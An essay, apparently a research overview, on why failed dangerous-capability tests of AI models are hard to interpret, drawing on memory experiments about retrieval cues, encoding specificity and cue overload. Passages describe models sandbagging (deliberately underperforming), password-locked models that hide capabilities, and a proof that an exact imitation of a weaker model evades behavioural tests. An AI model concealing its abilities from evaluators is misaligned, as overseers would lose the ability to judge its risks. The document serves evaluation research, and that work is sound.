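# Cue Dependence and the Completeness of Dangerous Capability Elicitation

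## What a failed capability test can mean

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would threaten public safety, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network unaided. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist groups run others. Success is fairly easy to interpret, because it shows that the model can do the task it was given. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model's performance depends a great deal on how the tester asks, and a model that fails under one set of instructions may succeed under another. Psychologists ran into the same problem with human memory in the 1960s, when they found that people who had failed to recall a word would often produce it after a hint, which they call a retrieval cue. For AI models, the term covers anything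 given during a test that helps bring out stored knowledge or skill.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, fell short on such tests. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgment Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty".

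In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers examined the public evidence and agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they had doubts about one of the tests, an RNA sequence design task. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources and asked Anthropic to show how the score changes as the token allowance grows.

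### Four explanations for one low score

A low score on a test like this has at least four possible explanations. The model may lack the knowledge or skill to do the task. It may have the knowledge or skill, but the tester's cue may fail to bring it out. It may perform below its ability as a learned or chosen policy, which researchers call sandbagging. Or it may run out of time or lack a tool it needs, as the reviewers suspect happened in the RNA task.

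Some explanations for a failed test are easier to rule out than others. A larger budget can partly fix a lack of time or tools. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures among the obstacles that stop a model for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. A person can clear these obstacles by hand in a few runs, but can hardly do so across hundreds of tasks.

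Refusals are the most visible kind of withholding, and testers deal with them by asking for a model without its safeguards. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio had several variants of OpenAI's model, including one with no biological safeguards. On SecureBio's test about evading screening, an early variant without the external filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request. A tester who saw only the second variant would have recorded a failure that was caused by the safeguards and didn't measure the model's ability. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute likewise switched off the cyber safeguards before asking the models to break into a simulated company network, and both succeeded.

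Quiet underperformance is harder to catch than refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of one check, in which the company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous capability tests and had another model grade them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Such a check works only if the withholding leaves some trace in the text.

The remaining explanation is the wrong cue. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the best-known case, an old one in which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory bug) in a security benchmark. Another team then put the same model in a new scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it, and the model exploited 71% at the first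 attempt and 100% with several attempts. These figures do not separate the effect of better instructions from that of better tools, so they support the second and fourth explanations together. They rule out the first, because nobody had retrained the model between the two tests.

### What rests on the result

These tests measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to help with a weapon but reliably decline. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) discusses tests of what a model tends to do.

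The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of current practice, describes three common forms of assessment. A developer can compare a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough. It can test for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts regard as the bottleneck between a novice and a weapon. Or it can have people act out a long part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps. In all three, the reassuring result is that the model does poorly.

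Developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, then use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to go ahead with its development or release. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated its July models as High risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, found that none reached High in AI self-improvement, and chose safeguards to match. By November, only one of its two new models had reached High in self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

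A finding that one model lacks a capability can also affect judgments about later models. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 judgment, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below CB-2 too, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model. This reasoning is sensible if the weaknesses are real. But if some of them came from a small token allowance, and the next test used the same allowance, the second judgment would repeat the first one's error.

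### The ways of asking

Elicitation is the attempt to make a model show the most it can do on a task. The basic tool is the prompt, the text that a tester gives the model. A prompt may include worked examples, which are a few solved problems placed before the real one to show the model what form the answer should take. The model replies by sampling. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Testers who want a repeatable answer use greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most probable token. A prefill is text that the tester places at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

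None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Fine-tuning changes them through further training, often on a few worked examples. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score better more likely.

Developers vary in how much of this they do and how much they report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to use "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" to avoid underestimating its models. The assessors gave the developer 50% on this point because it had not argued that its efforts would match a likely attacker's. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats any statement about a model's capability that doesn't say how the capability was elicited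 as a statement about a testing configuration only. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which the choice of elicitation mattered much more than the choice of model version on certain agentic tasks.

### Storage and access in human memory

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of naming the capital of Laos and then choosing it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people fail the first task and pass the second. The two results are evidence of different things, because the second question contains the answer.

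To test whether forgotten material was gone, psychologists had to avoid that flaw by finding a hint that would help a person recall a word without revealing it. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) used category names as hints. It distinguished availability, whether something is in storage at all, from accessibility, whether a person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test.

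Their subjects were 929 high-school students, after exclusions, in and around Toronto. Each student heard one list once, on tape. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, with 1, 2 or 4 words per category, making nine kinds of list. Each category name came before its words, as in "weapons—bomb, cannon", and students were told to remember only the words. For the recall test, half the students in each class got a booklet with the category names printed in it, and half got one with only numbered blank lines. The students didn't know there would be two versions until they opened the booklets.

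The category names helped most on the 48-word list with one word per category. Students given the names recalled about 35 words (73.6%), while students without them recalled between 15 and 16. That is a gap of 19.8 words, or 126% more with the names. The gap shrank as lists got shorter and as the number of words per category rose. With 24 words in groups of four, students averaged 15.1 words with the names and 13.4 without. The difference was statistically significant on all nine lists except the one with 12 words in groups of four.

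Both groups had heard the same words under the same conditions, so on average they had stored the same words when the test began. The gap in their scores therefore arose during recall, and the students without category names must have stored many words that they could not recall.

One objection is that the cued students were guessing. Someone who sees "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering anything. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this against published norms for how often people name each word when given its category. On the list with the 15.1 and 13.4 averages, the cued students wrote down 3.1 more words than the others, and by the norms only 0.16 of those should have been right by luck. The real gain was 1.7 words. On the long list, the gap was almost twenty words. Even if students had guessed for all 48 categories, at the highest average rate Tulving and Pearlstone give for any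 list, they would have gotten fewer than four words right by luck.

After the first test, every student took a second one with the category names. Students who hadn't had the names the first time now recalled more on all lists but one, though they never caught up with the others. Students who had the names both times didn't improve (they averaged 21.17 words, then 21.20), so a second attempt helped substantially only when it came with a new cue. On the first test, the uncued students had mostly missed whole categories. When they recalled any word from a category of two or four words, they recalled as many of its words as the cued students did, an average of 2.32 in both groups.

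The experiment could show that a word was in memory, but not that it was absent. Even with the category names in front of them, students missed about a quarter of the long list. Those words may have been lost from memory, or a stronger cue might have helped students recall them, which Tulving and Pearlstone thought quite possible.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capability

Tulving and Pearlstone needed hundreds of students to make sure that two groups had stored the same material. A tester who runs one language model under two prompts uses the same weights both times, so the stored material cannot differ. Guessing is a bigger problem, however, because a prompt can be as long and as informative as the tester likes.

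Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, account for that problem in their definitions, which they call informal. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively supply the capability. In their example, the task is translating single words from French into English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, since a model that knows no French could look the words up. The dictionary is a case of leakage, which is information in a cue that lets the model reach an answer it never stored.

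A capability is hidden from a developer or an auditor if the model has it and that party knows no prompt that brings it out. A capability can therefore be hidden from the company that trained the model but obvious to a user who stumbled on the right wording. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so that they could test elicitation methods on a capability they knew was there.

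The definition depends on what counts as "reasonable", and the dictionary is an easy case. Three worked translations in the prompt probably teach the model no French, but three hundred might teach it some. A detailed plan for an attack, with the model left to fill in the commands, falls in between. Two careful testers could disagree about whether success under that prompt shows that the model has the skill of attacking networks, and the definition does not settle the disagreement.

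### Proving presence and proving absence

Write R for the set of reasonable prompts for some task. The definitions then come to this:

- The model possesses the capability if there is at least one prompt p in R under which it exhibits the capability.
- The model lacks the capability if, for every prompt p in R, it fails to exhibit it.

One working prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that the model lacks it requires ruling out every prompt in R, a set nobody can list. A tester who has tried fifty prompts has checked fifty members of R, and the next one may work. Greenblatt and colleagues also conclude from their definition that non-possession is difficult to show, because a hard-to-find prompt might still exist. Repeated failure does lower the probability that the model has the capability, by an amount that depends on how likely each attempt would have been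 to succeed if it did.

Success with a cue proves that a model has a capability only if the cue does not leak the answer and the success holds across representative inputs. A single correct answer to a four-option question is weak evidence because a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The proof is also limited to the task tested. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate the real risk.

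Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, says it is well known that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and offers a reason unrelated to finding the right prompt. He describes any agent by the distinctions it can draw between inputs. A model that draws all of its evaluator's distinctions, and some more, can always ignore the extra ones and answer like a weaker model. A model that draws fewer must give the same answer to any two inputs it cannot tell apart, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice. From this Mahran proves that no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, and concludes that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates. His theorem covers the worst case, in which a model knows how its evaluator perceives and conceals its ability without error. It does not estimate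 how often real failures are of that kind. For a model that is trying its best, the remaining difficulty is the older one, that the evaluator may not have tried the right prompt.

Who might find the untried prompt depends on the risk. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's result reflects its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget, and that an outsider with more computing power or a better scaffold can exceed it. The paper therefore recommends that developers publish such results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, the evaluator has to worry only about what other people could elicit from the model. That set is large, and it grows when the weights are public, because users can then fine-tune the model. The definition of possession that Greenblatt and colleagues use deliberately excludes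 whatever a user could obtain that way.

A model acting on its own against its developer's wishes is not limited by human ingenuity, since it might use abilities that no evaluator has managed to bring out. Anthropic's case that its models pose little danger of this sort nevertheless starts from the claim, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that they "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The first limitation the report lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

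## Encoding specificity, or why a cue must match how something was learned

Tulving and Pearlstone's students had already heard the category names on the tape before those names helped them as cues. "Weapons" may have helped because it would bring "bomb" to mind for almost anyone, or because these students had heard the two words together in this list.

If a cue works through general association, a tester can pick one that most people connect with the answer, without knowing how anyone learned the material. But if it works through a connection formed during learning, an obvious cue may bring out nothing and an odd one may work very well.

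### The principle and its rival

Encoding is the processing that turns an experience into a stored memory. According to the encoding specificity principle, a cue works to the extent that it matches how the person encoded the item. *Encoding specificity revisited* (Hannon and Craik, 2001) quotes the principle's best-known statement, from a 1973 paper by Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson: "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective".

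Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, held that a cue, however strongly associated with a word, could not help a person remember it unless they had encoded the word in relation to that cue. Looking back, Thomson (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, gave a less strict version, in which a cue's effectiveness "varies directly with the extent it matches" what the person stored.

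The rival view, which Thomson and Tulving called associative continuity, is that one word can cue recall of another if the two are already strongly associated. If "white" makes people think of "black", then "white" should help someone recall BLACK from a list, whatever that person was thinking while studying it.

Encoding specificity is a stronger claim than the idea that strongly associated cues help, though the two are easy to confuse. Such cues usually do help, which is consistent with both views. Someone who studies BLACK on its own may well think of white, so "white" is a good cue later on either view. The two views differ only for a person who encoded BLACK in some other way.

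Fowler (2011), in *Discrimination problems in context-dependent memory*, describes the experiment by Tulving and Osler (1968) that started the argument. They gave people lists of 24 words, some with a weakly associated word alongside. The weak associate helped at the test only if people had also seen it during study, and a different weak associate could not take its place. An anonymous reviewer objected vehemently, asking whether Tulving and Osler really meant that an experimenter cannot make use of what a person knew before the experiment.

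Thomson, then a new student of Tulving's, also had doubts. He recalls that Tulving humiliated him at their first meeting and that he avoided Tulving for three months while running experiments meant to reveal his supervisor's "foolishness", but the results supported Tulving.

### Weak cues that worked and strong cues that failed

In their 1970 paper, Thomson and Tulving used 48 words from published norms of what people say when they hear a given word. Each word had a strong cue and a weak one. On average, 42% of people in the norms had responded to the strong cue with the target word, and 1% had done so for the weak cue. For BLACK, the strong cue was "white" and the weak cue was "train". For STEAK, they were "meat" and "knife". The experimenters chose cues for each word that they judged unrelated to each other.

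In the first experiment, 180 students each saw 24 of these words, for three seconds per word. Some saw the words alone, some with the weak cues and some with the strong ones. At the test they got no cues, weak cues or strong cues. Students who had studied the words alone recalled 14.1 words without cues and 19.0 with strong cues, which is consistent with both views. Students who had studied with weak cues recalled 10.7 words without cues and 15.7 when they got the weak cues again. But weak cues didn't help students who had not seen them before.

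The crucial group studied with weak cues and was then tested with strong ones. They should have recalled no more than the 10.7 words that students managed without cues if encoding specificity held strictly, and close to 19.0 if associative continuity did. They recalled 13.9, which fit neither prediction.

Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and studied each word by itself. To prevent this in the second experiment, they had three groups first study two lists with weak cues and gave them the same cues at the test, so that the students would learn to rely on them. Some of these students then unexpectedly got strong cues on the third or fourth list. Three other groups started with two lists that had no cues.

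| Cue during study | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 10.3 | 16.8 and 16.3 |
| Weak | 7.1 | 18.3 | 5.4 and 5.5 |

The numbers show how many of 24 words students recalled on average. The 11.0 and the 18.3 come from the first two lists, and the rest come from the later ones. Two groups took each strong-cue test. Strong cues raised recall by more than five words for students who had studied the words alone, but did not help students who had studied with weak cues. Their scores of 5.4 and 5.5 did not differ significantly from the 7.1 that students recalled with no cue.

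The sudden switch might have confused people, or they might have learned from two lists of weak cues to answer every cue with a weak associate. A third experiment therefore mixed strong and weak pairs within each list, and the test sheet for the last list marked the cues as "old" or "new". The 24 students recalled 73% of the words they had studied with weak cues when the same cues appeared at test, but only 33% when strong cues replaced them. The lower figure is about the same as uncued recall in the earlier experiments, although the third experiment had no uncued condition.

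One result fit neither view well. Students who studied words with their strong cues and were then given the weak ones recalled 3%. In the first experiment, students recalled 9.2 words out of 24 after the same switch. Thomson and Tulving could not explain the drop, and they conceded that the gap between 33% and 3% fits associative continuity somewhat better than their own view. They claimed only that their view did better "on balance".

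When psychologists repeated the work later in the 1970s, strong cues sometimes helped even people who had studied with weak ones. It is therefore much safer to claim that a weak cue helps if people saw it while studying than to claim that a strong cue they hadn't seen never helps.

The students with strong cues may have failed to think of the word, or they may have thought of it, doubted it and left the line blank. Zeelenberg (2005), in *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory*, discusses Higham's 2002 attempt to separate these explanations by making people answer every item. It then no longer mattered which cue they had studied with, and Higham concluded that the original effect came from how people judged their answers. Zeelenberg replied that the 1970 design mixes up more than one factor. In three experiments with a design he considered more appropriate, the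 study cue still affected recall when people had to answer.

*Generation failure*, a later set of experiments with the original procedure, reports that some guidance about how strongly cue and target were associated greatly improved recall with strong cues. The guidance helped people both to come up with the target word and to recognize it. A strong cue that fails on its own may therefore work once the person knows what sort of link to look for, so a tester who has tried a cue only without such guidance has not ruled it out.

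### Failing to recognize a word and then recalling it

In a recognition test, people see the answer and say whether they know it. This seems like the most generous test possible, and people usually do score higher on it than on recall tests. An influential theory in the 1960s explained this by proposing that to recall a word, a person first thinks of candidates and then recognizes the right one. If so, nobody should be able to recall a word that they can't recognize.

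Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, showed that people can fail to recognize words they can recall. Sixteen students studied 48 pairs, such as TOOTH–ACHE and AIR–PORT, until they could recall the second word of every pair when given the first, twice in a row. They then got a sheet with the 48 second words mixed with 48 others, and unlimited time to check off the ones they had learned. On average they missed 4.6, about a tenth of the words they had just recalled perfectly.

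The 1973 experiment by Tulving and Thomson made the gap far larger. Hannon and Craik describe its four stages:

1. People studied pairs such as "whisky–WATER". They had to remember the word in capitals, and the experimenters told them that the other word might help later. The pair made them think of water as something to drink.
2. They then saw a new cue, "lake", which is strongly associated with water but suggests something to swim in. They wrote down six words that it brought to mind, and "water" was often among them.
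3. They looked over the words they had written and circled any that they remembered from the study list.
4. Finally, they saw "whisky" again and tried to recall the word that had gone with it.

At the third stage, people recognized 24% of the target words they had written down. At the fourth, they recalled 63% of the targets. Many people wrote "water", failed to recognize it as a target, and then recalled it when they saw "whisky".

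Recognition varied widely between words. People recognized QUEEN and STUPID more than half the time, but nobody recognized COLD, LIGHT, HIGH, SHORT or WATER, although 13 to 21 people had written down each one. Hannon and Craik suspected that the two cues for each of these words suggested different meanings. For instance, "head" with LIGHT suggests a lamp, while "dark" suggests brightness.

The pattern across studies is regular enough to write down. Tulving and Wiseman collected 40 conditions from 12 experiments. If *r* is the share of all target words that people recognize, they found that the share of *recalled* words that people recognize is roughly

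*r* + ½(*r* − *r*²).

With *r* at 0.4, this gives 0.52. The result would be 1 if recognition were a step within recall, and 0.4 if the two were independent. So a tester who knows that someone can recall a word learns surprisingly little about whether they will recognize it. Ozubko (2021) still describes recognition failure as a reliable finding.

All of this concerns words that people had studied minutes before. Knowledge that someone picked up years ago might behave differently, and it is closer to what a capability test is meant to measure. Muter (1978) tested such knowledge in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* by leaving out the study stage. He gave 54 students a list of 32 fairly common surnames and asked them to circle those of people who had been famous before 1950. Half the surnames, including Bryan and Davis, belonged to such people. A few pages later, the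 students saw each famous person's given names and a brief description, and filled in the surname.

They had not circled 53.4% of the names they later recalled. This happened at least twice for each of the 16 names, and overall recall was significantly higher than recognition.

Muter did not think the students were just more cautious about circling a name than about writing one, because they circled 78 wrong names and wrote in only 37 wrong answers. None of them reported leaving out a name because the person didn't seem famous enough. A more serious worry is that the surnames had all appeared on the earlier page, which may have made them easier to think of. Muter accepted that an earlier recognition test might improve later recall, and noted that the word-list experiments share the problem. But students who were simply filling in names from the earlier page would have put many of them in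 the wrong places, and only 11 of the wrong answers were names from that page.

Recognition failure also depends on the answer having more than one meaning for the person who sees it. A common surname like "Davis" may bring to mind a neighbor when seen on its own, while the description leads to a different Davis. Recognition failure almost disappears with surnames that hardly anyone shares with the famous bearer, such as Kierkegaard.

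So no single type of test is always the most sensitive, not even one that shows the answer. Batalis's question about the capital of Laos is easier with the answer on the page, but Muter's students did better when they had to produce the answer. If a language model fails a multiple-choice test about a laboratory procedure, an open question might still get it to describe the procedure. According to Tulving, recall can beat recognition only when the two tests come with different cues. He was confident that his students would have recognized ACHE at least as often as they recalled it if the recognition test had also shown TOOTH. A tester who wants the most sensitive test should therefore show the answer alongside the best available cue, rather than in place of it, and then allow for guessing.

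### How much the surroundings matter

"Whisky" changes what a person takes "water" to mean. A room or a smell present during learning usually doesn't, but the principle should also apply to it if people encode it along with the words.

In a famous experiment that Godden and Baddeley published in 1975, divers heard lists of words either on land or underwater and tried to recall them four minutes later in one place or the other. Each diver did all four combinations. According to Vaia's *Cue Dependent Forgetting*, after learning on land they recalled an average of 13.5 words on land and 8.6 underwater. After learning underwater, they recalled 11.4 underwater and 8.4 on land. Overall, they recalled about 46% more words when the places matched.

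Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory* raises the objection that moving between land and water might itself disrupt memory. Godden and Baddeley had already tested this in a second experiment, and found that divers who went into the water and came back did about as well as divers who stayed on land. The objection that has lasted is that the main result may not be real.

Murre (2021) tested 16 divers in Amsterdam for the first published replication attempt, *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*. The divers did not remember more when they learned and recalled words in the same place, and they recalled words learned underwater better on land. Murre's *Addendum* (2022) corrected the statistical analysis and reached the same conclusion. Bibik, Arnett and colleagues (2026) used virtual environments in *The Use of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden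 and Baddeley* and also failed to reproduce the original result.

Neither attempt copied the original experiment exactly. The original divers dived to about seven meters in cold open water off Scotland and completed the four conditions over four days. Murre's divers used a heated pool 1.8 meters deep and finished in about an hour and a half, while a television crew filmed them. The smaller change of setting may have weakened the effect, and words from earlier lists may have interfered with later ones. But Murre calculated an effect size of at least 2.7 from the original statistics, and psychologists normally call 0.8 large. An effect that strong should have appeared despite some changes in procedure.

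Meta-analyses find that physical surroundings have a modest effect on memory. Smith and Handy (2015), in *The crutch of context-dependency*, cite one from 2001 with an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations. The newest, *Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory* (2026), covers 33 studies with 2,177 people and finds an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a person tested in the original context would outscore a person tested in a different one about 59% of the time. The effect was weaker when people were told to connect items in pairs, which gave them a cue other than the surroundings.

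Some backgrounds are stronger cues. Smith and Handy report effects above one standard deviation for videos of places. In their own experiment, 337 students learned the English meanings of 20 Tagalog words, each printed over a photograph. On the first practice test, students who saw the same photographs again recalled 61% of the meanings, compared with 50% for students who saw new ones.

The students then kept practicing, some with the same photograph for a word every time and some with a new one each round. Those who saw the same photograph scored higher during practice, but their scores dropped further when the photographs were removed for the final test. The two groups did not differ significantly on that test. Practice scores with a constant photograph had overstated how well the students did without it. For a tester, this suggests that the choice of cue matters most for things learned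 in only one setting.

### The charge of circularity

No experiment could count against the encoding specificity principle if successful recall is the only evidence that a cue matched what the person stored. A defender could attribute every failure to a mismatch and every success to a match. Simply Psychology's *Context and State-Dependent Memory* calls the argument circular for this reason.

Thomson and Tulving came close to this trap in 1970. When strong cues helped more than their hypothesis allowed, they suggested that some students had not encoded the words as intended. Researchers can rescue any hypothesis with an explanation like this if they add it after seeing the results and don't test it.

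The second experiment shows how to avoid circular reasoning. The experimenter decides what people see during study and which cue they get later, and takes the strength of each cue from norms that other people supplied, so the prediction is fixed before anyone recalls a word. Strong cues could easily have helped the students who had learned to rely on weak ones, and that would have counted against the encoding specificity principle.

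Some separate evidence also indicated that the students had come to rely on the weak cues. When they got the same cues back, they recalled 18.3 words, compared with 15.7 in the first experiment. This is only suggestive because the lists were different, but it doesn't depend on the disputed result.

Hannon and Craik measured this match by having 20 judges rate how similar a word's meaning was in its study pair and in its later pair. The judges rated the meanings as more alike when the two pairs had the same kind of relation. For example, "groom–WOMAN" and "man–WOMAN" are both contrasts, while "female–WOMAN" is a similarity. Sixty other people then went through the four stages of the 1973 experiment. They recognized 53% of the words they had written down when both pairs were contrasts, and 32% when the study pair was a contrast and the later pair was a similarity.

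The opposite switch did not lower recognition, although the principle predicts that it should. People who had studied "milkmaid–WOMAN" recognized the word 46% of the time, whether the cue was "female" or "man". Hannon and Craik concluded that something besides the match between cue and encoding affected recognition, perhaps the richer encoding that a similar pair encourages. The prediction partly failed, which could not have happened if the principle were circular.

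The objection still applies, but only when nobody controlled the learning. If someone forgets a childhood friend's name, an observer has no independent record of how they encoded it, and so can only guess that the cue didn't match. Tulving himself described the "major challenge" for memory theory as the relation between what is stored and what the cue supplies.

An evaluator of language models can fall into the same circular reasoning. No number of failed tests can refute the claim that a model has a dangerous skill but no prompt so far has matched its training. The claim is testable only if someone can say beforehand which prompts should match. Researchers who train a model themselves can do this, because they can choose the text that teaches it a fact and then vary the question, but an outside tester who has never seen the training data cannot. According to Goh's summary, Nairne argues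 that match alone does not predict recall, so even a good measure of match would leave some failures unexplained.

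## Cue overload, or why a cue must not point to too many things

Cue overload means that a cue works less well the more items it is linked to, so a cue can match what a person stored and still fail. *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match* (Lu and Goh, 2009) gives the example of someone who studied NAIL next to FINGER. The hint "a part of the human body" should help that person, but it should help less if the list also contained TOE and HAND, since the hint fits all three words.

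### One category name for many words

The psychologists Watkins and Watkins named the principle in 1975, while trying to explain a familiar laboratory result. If people study one short list of animals after another, with a test after each, they recall less and less of each new list. Their recall improves again when the lists switch to another category. One possible reason for the decline is that people store the later lists less well.

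Fowler describes how Watkins and Watkins checked this. People studied 20 short lists of words, each followed by a distracting task. The first and last lists didn't count. The other 18 came from six categories, three lists per category. People had to recall the words straight away for only three of those 18 lists. At the end of the session, they tried to recall the words from every list.

On the immediate tests, recall fell as usual. On the final test, people recalled the early and late lists from a category equally well, so they must have stored them about equally well. The load on the category name had changed across the immediate tests, from one list at first to three later. On the final test, the name covered all three lists, whichever list a word came from. A second experiment varied the number of words per category, and the category names worked less well for the larger categories.

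Other experiments directly varied how many words shared a cue. *Memory as Discrimination* (Poirier, Nairne and colleagues, 2012) describes one by Craik and Tulving in which a single cue served for one, four or eight words, and success was inversely proportional to that number. Fowler also describes work by Moscovitch and Craik in which people answered a question about each word while studying it, such as whether it rhymed with "fog" or fitted a certain sentence. The question later served as the cue. Recall fell when ten words shared a question, and it fell most for questions about meaning, which were otherwise the better cues.

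However, the cue-overload principle does not specify how fast a cue loses its power or which cue a person is using, as Gardiner (1983) notes in *Tests of the Generality of the Cue-Overload Principle*. If people recall less of a long list, a supporter can say they used an overloaded cue, such as "the last list". But if people recall less of each successive list, the supporter has to assume they weren't using that cue, since it would have kept the lists apart. The argument can become circular, as it can with encoding specificity. Gardiner's experiments also showed that the principle made poor predictions when some words were more typical of their category than others, so the strength of each item's link to the cue matters as well as the number of items.

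### The fan effect

Psychologists found much the same thing with facts. In an experiment that John Anderson published in 1974, people studied sentences that placed a person in a location, such as "the lawyer is in the park". They later took longer to recognize a sentence they had studied if its person or place had appeared in more of the other sentences. The number of facts linked to a concept is its fan, and the slowing is called the fan effect.

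A higher fan also causes mistakes. In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had 112 people study 60 such sentences for five seconds each, do arithmetic for two minutes, and then sort true sentences from false ones that recombined the same people and places. The participants got 91.2% right when the fan was one, 82.4% when it was two and 71.8% when it was four.

### When extra cues get in the way

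Slamecka found in the late 1960s that people who were shown some of the words from a list they had studied recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who were shown none, although one might expect the reminders to help. In Roediger's *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, people who saw a category name along with some of its words also recalled fewer of the others than people who saw only the name.

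Cue overload could explain why showing people some of the list words again lowers their recall of the rest, as Gardiner sets out. Showing a word again is like adding another word to the list, so the category name points to more words. This also fits the stranger finding that showing words from the same category lowers recall even if those words were never on the list. But extra cues do help if they remind people of a whole category they would otherwise have missed. Recall falls when the cues go beyond what people need to remember the category.

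Reminders that help people recall some items can make them recall fewer of the others. In *Recall as a self-limiting process*, Roediger gave people the names of only some of the categories they had studied. They recalled more from those categories and less from the rest, and the loss grew with the number of names he gave.

Recalling one item can also make related items harder to recall. *A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm and Levy, 2012) reviews close to 200 studies of this effect. In the standard procedure, people study pairs such as fruit–lemon, fruit–banana and metal–iron, and then practice recalling "lemon" from "fruit–le". Later they are worse at recalling "banana" than "iron", because they practiced another fruit but no other metal. Psychologists disagree about the reason. "Lemon" may have become so strong that it crowds out "banana",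 or the mind may actively suppress "banana" while searching for "lemon". Storm and Levy favor suppression, partly because studying "lemon" again, without practicing recall, strengthens it but usually doesn't make "banana" harder to recall. They accept that crowding out probably plays some part.

A tester who puts worked examples in a prompt is also showing the model part of a list before asking for the rest. The examples may cue the right subject, or they may bias the model toward more answers of the same kind. The memory experiments can't show which effect is larger in a language model, but they are a reason to try the same question without the examples.

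### Match or distinctiveness

Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, went further, arguing that the link between match and recall is "essentially correlational rather than causal". A closer match usually helps because it also tends to separate the target from its competitors. A closer match that doesn't separate them may make no difference or even reduce recall. Nairne compared this to the brightness of a light, which depends on the contrast with its surroundings.

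Lu and Goh describe his thought experiment. A person memorizes several events and has to recall the first, which has two features. Giving both features as cues matches the memory better than giving one. But if every other event shares the second feature, the second cue doesn't help the person tell the first event from the rest.

Nairne accepts Thomson and Tulving's claim that a cue must have some link to the stored item. He disputes the broader idea that a closer match between cue and item means more recall. Poirier and colleagues complain that many people confuse this idea with encoding specificity.

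Lu and Goh tested the thought experiment on 40 students. In each round, a student saw ten pairs of unrelated words, such as ABORT–DONKEY, and then had to recall the second word of one pair. The cue was either "abort" alone or "abort" with the category name "a four-footed animal". When the other nine second words were unrelated to donkeys, adding the category name raised recall from 24% to 37%. When they were all four-footed animals, recall was 28% with or without the category name.

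The match between the cues at study and test still mattered when cue load stayed the same. In a second experiment, 40 other students studied weakly related pairs such as TEA–POT. At the test, they saw either the word they had studied with the target or a new word that was strongly or weakly related to the target. The experimenters also varied whether other words in the round were linked to the cue.

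| Cue at test | Few competitors | Many competitors |
|---|---|---|
| The word studied with the target | 41% | 24% |
| A new, strongly related word | 35% | 16% |
| A new, weakly related word | 17% | 1% |

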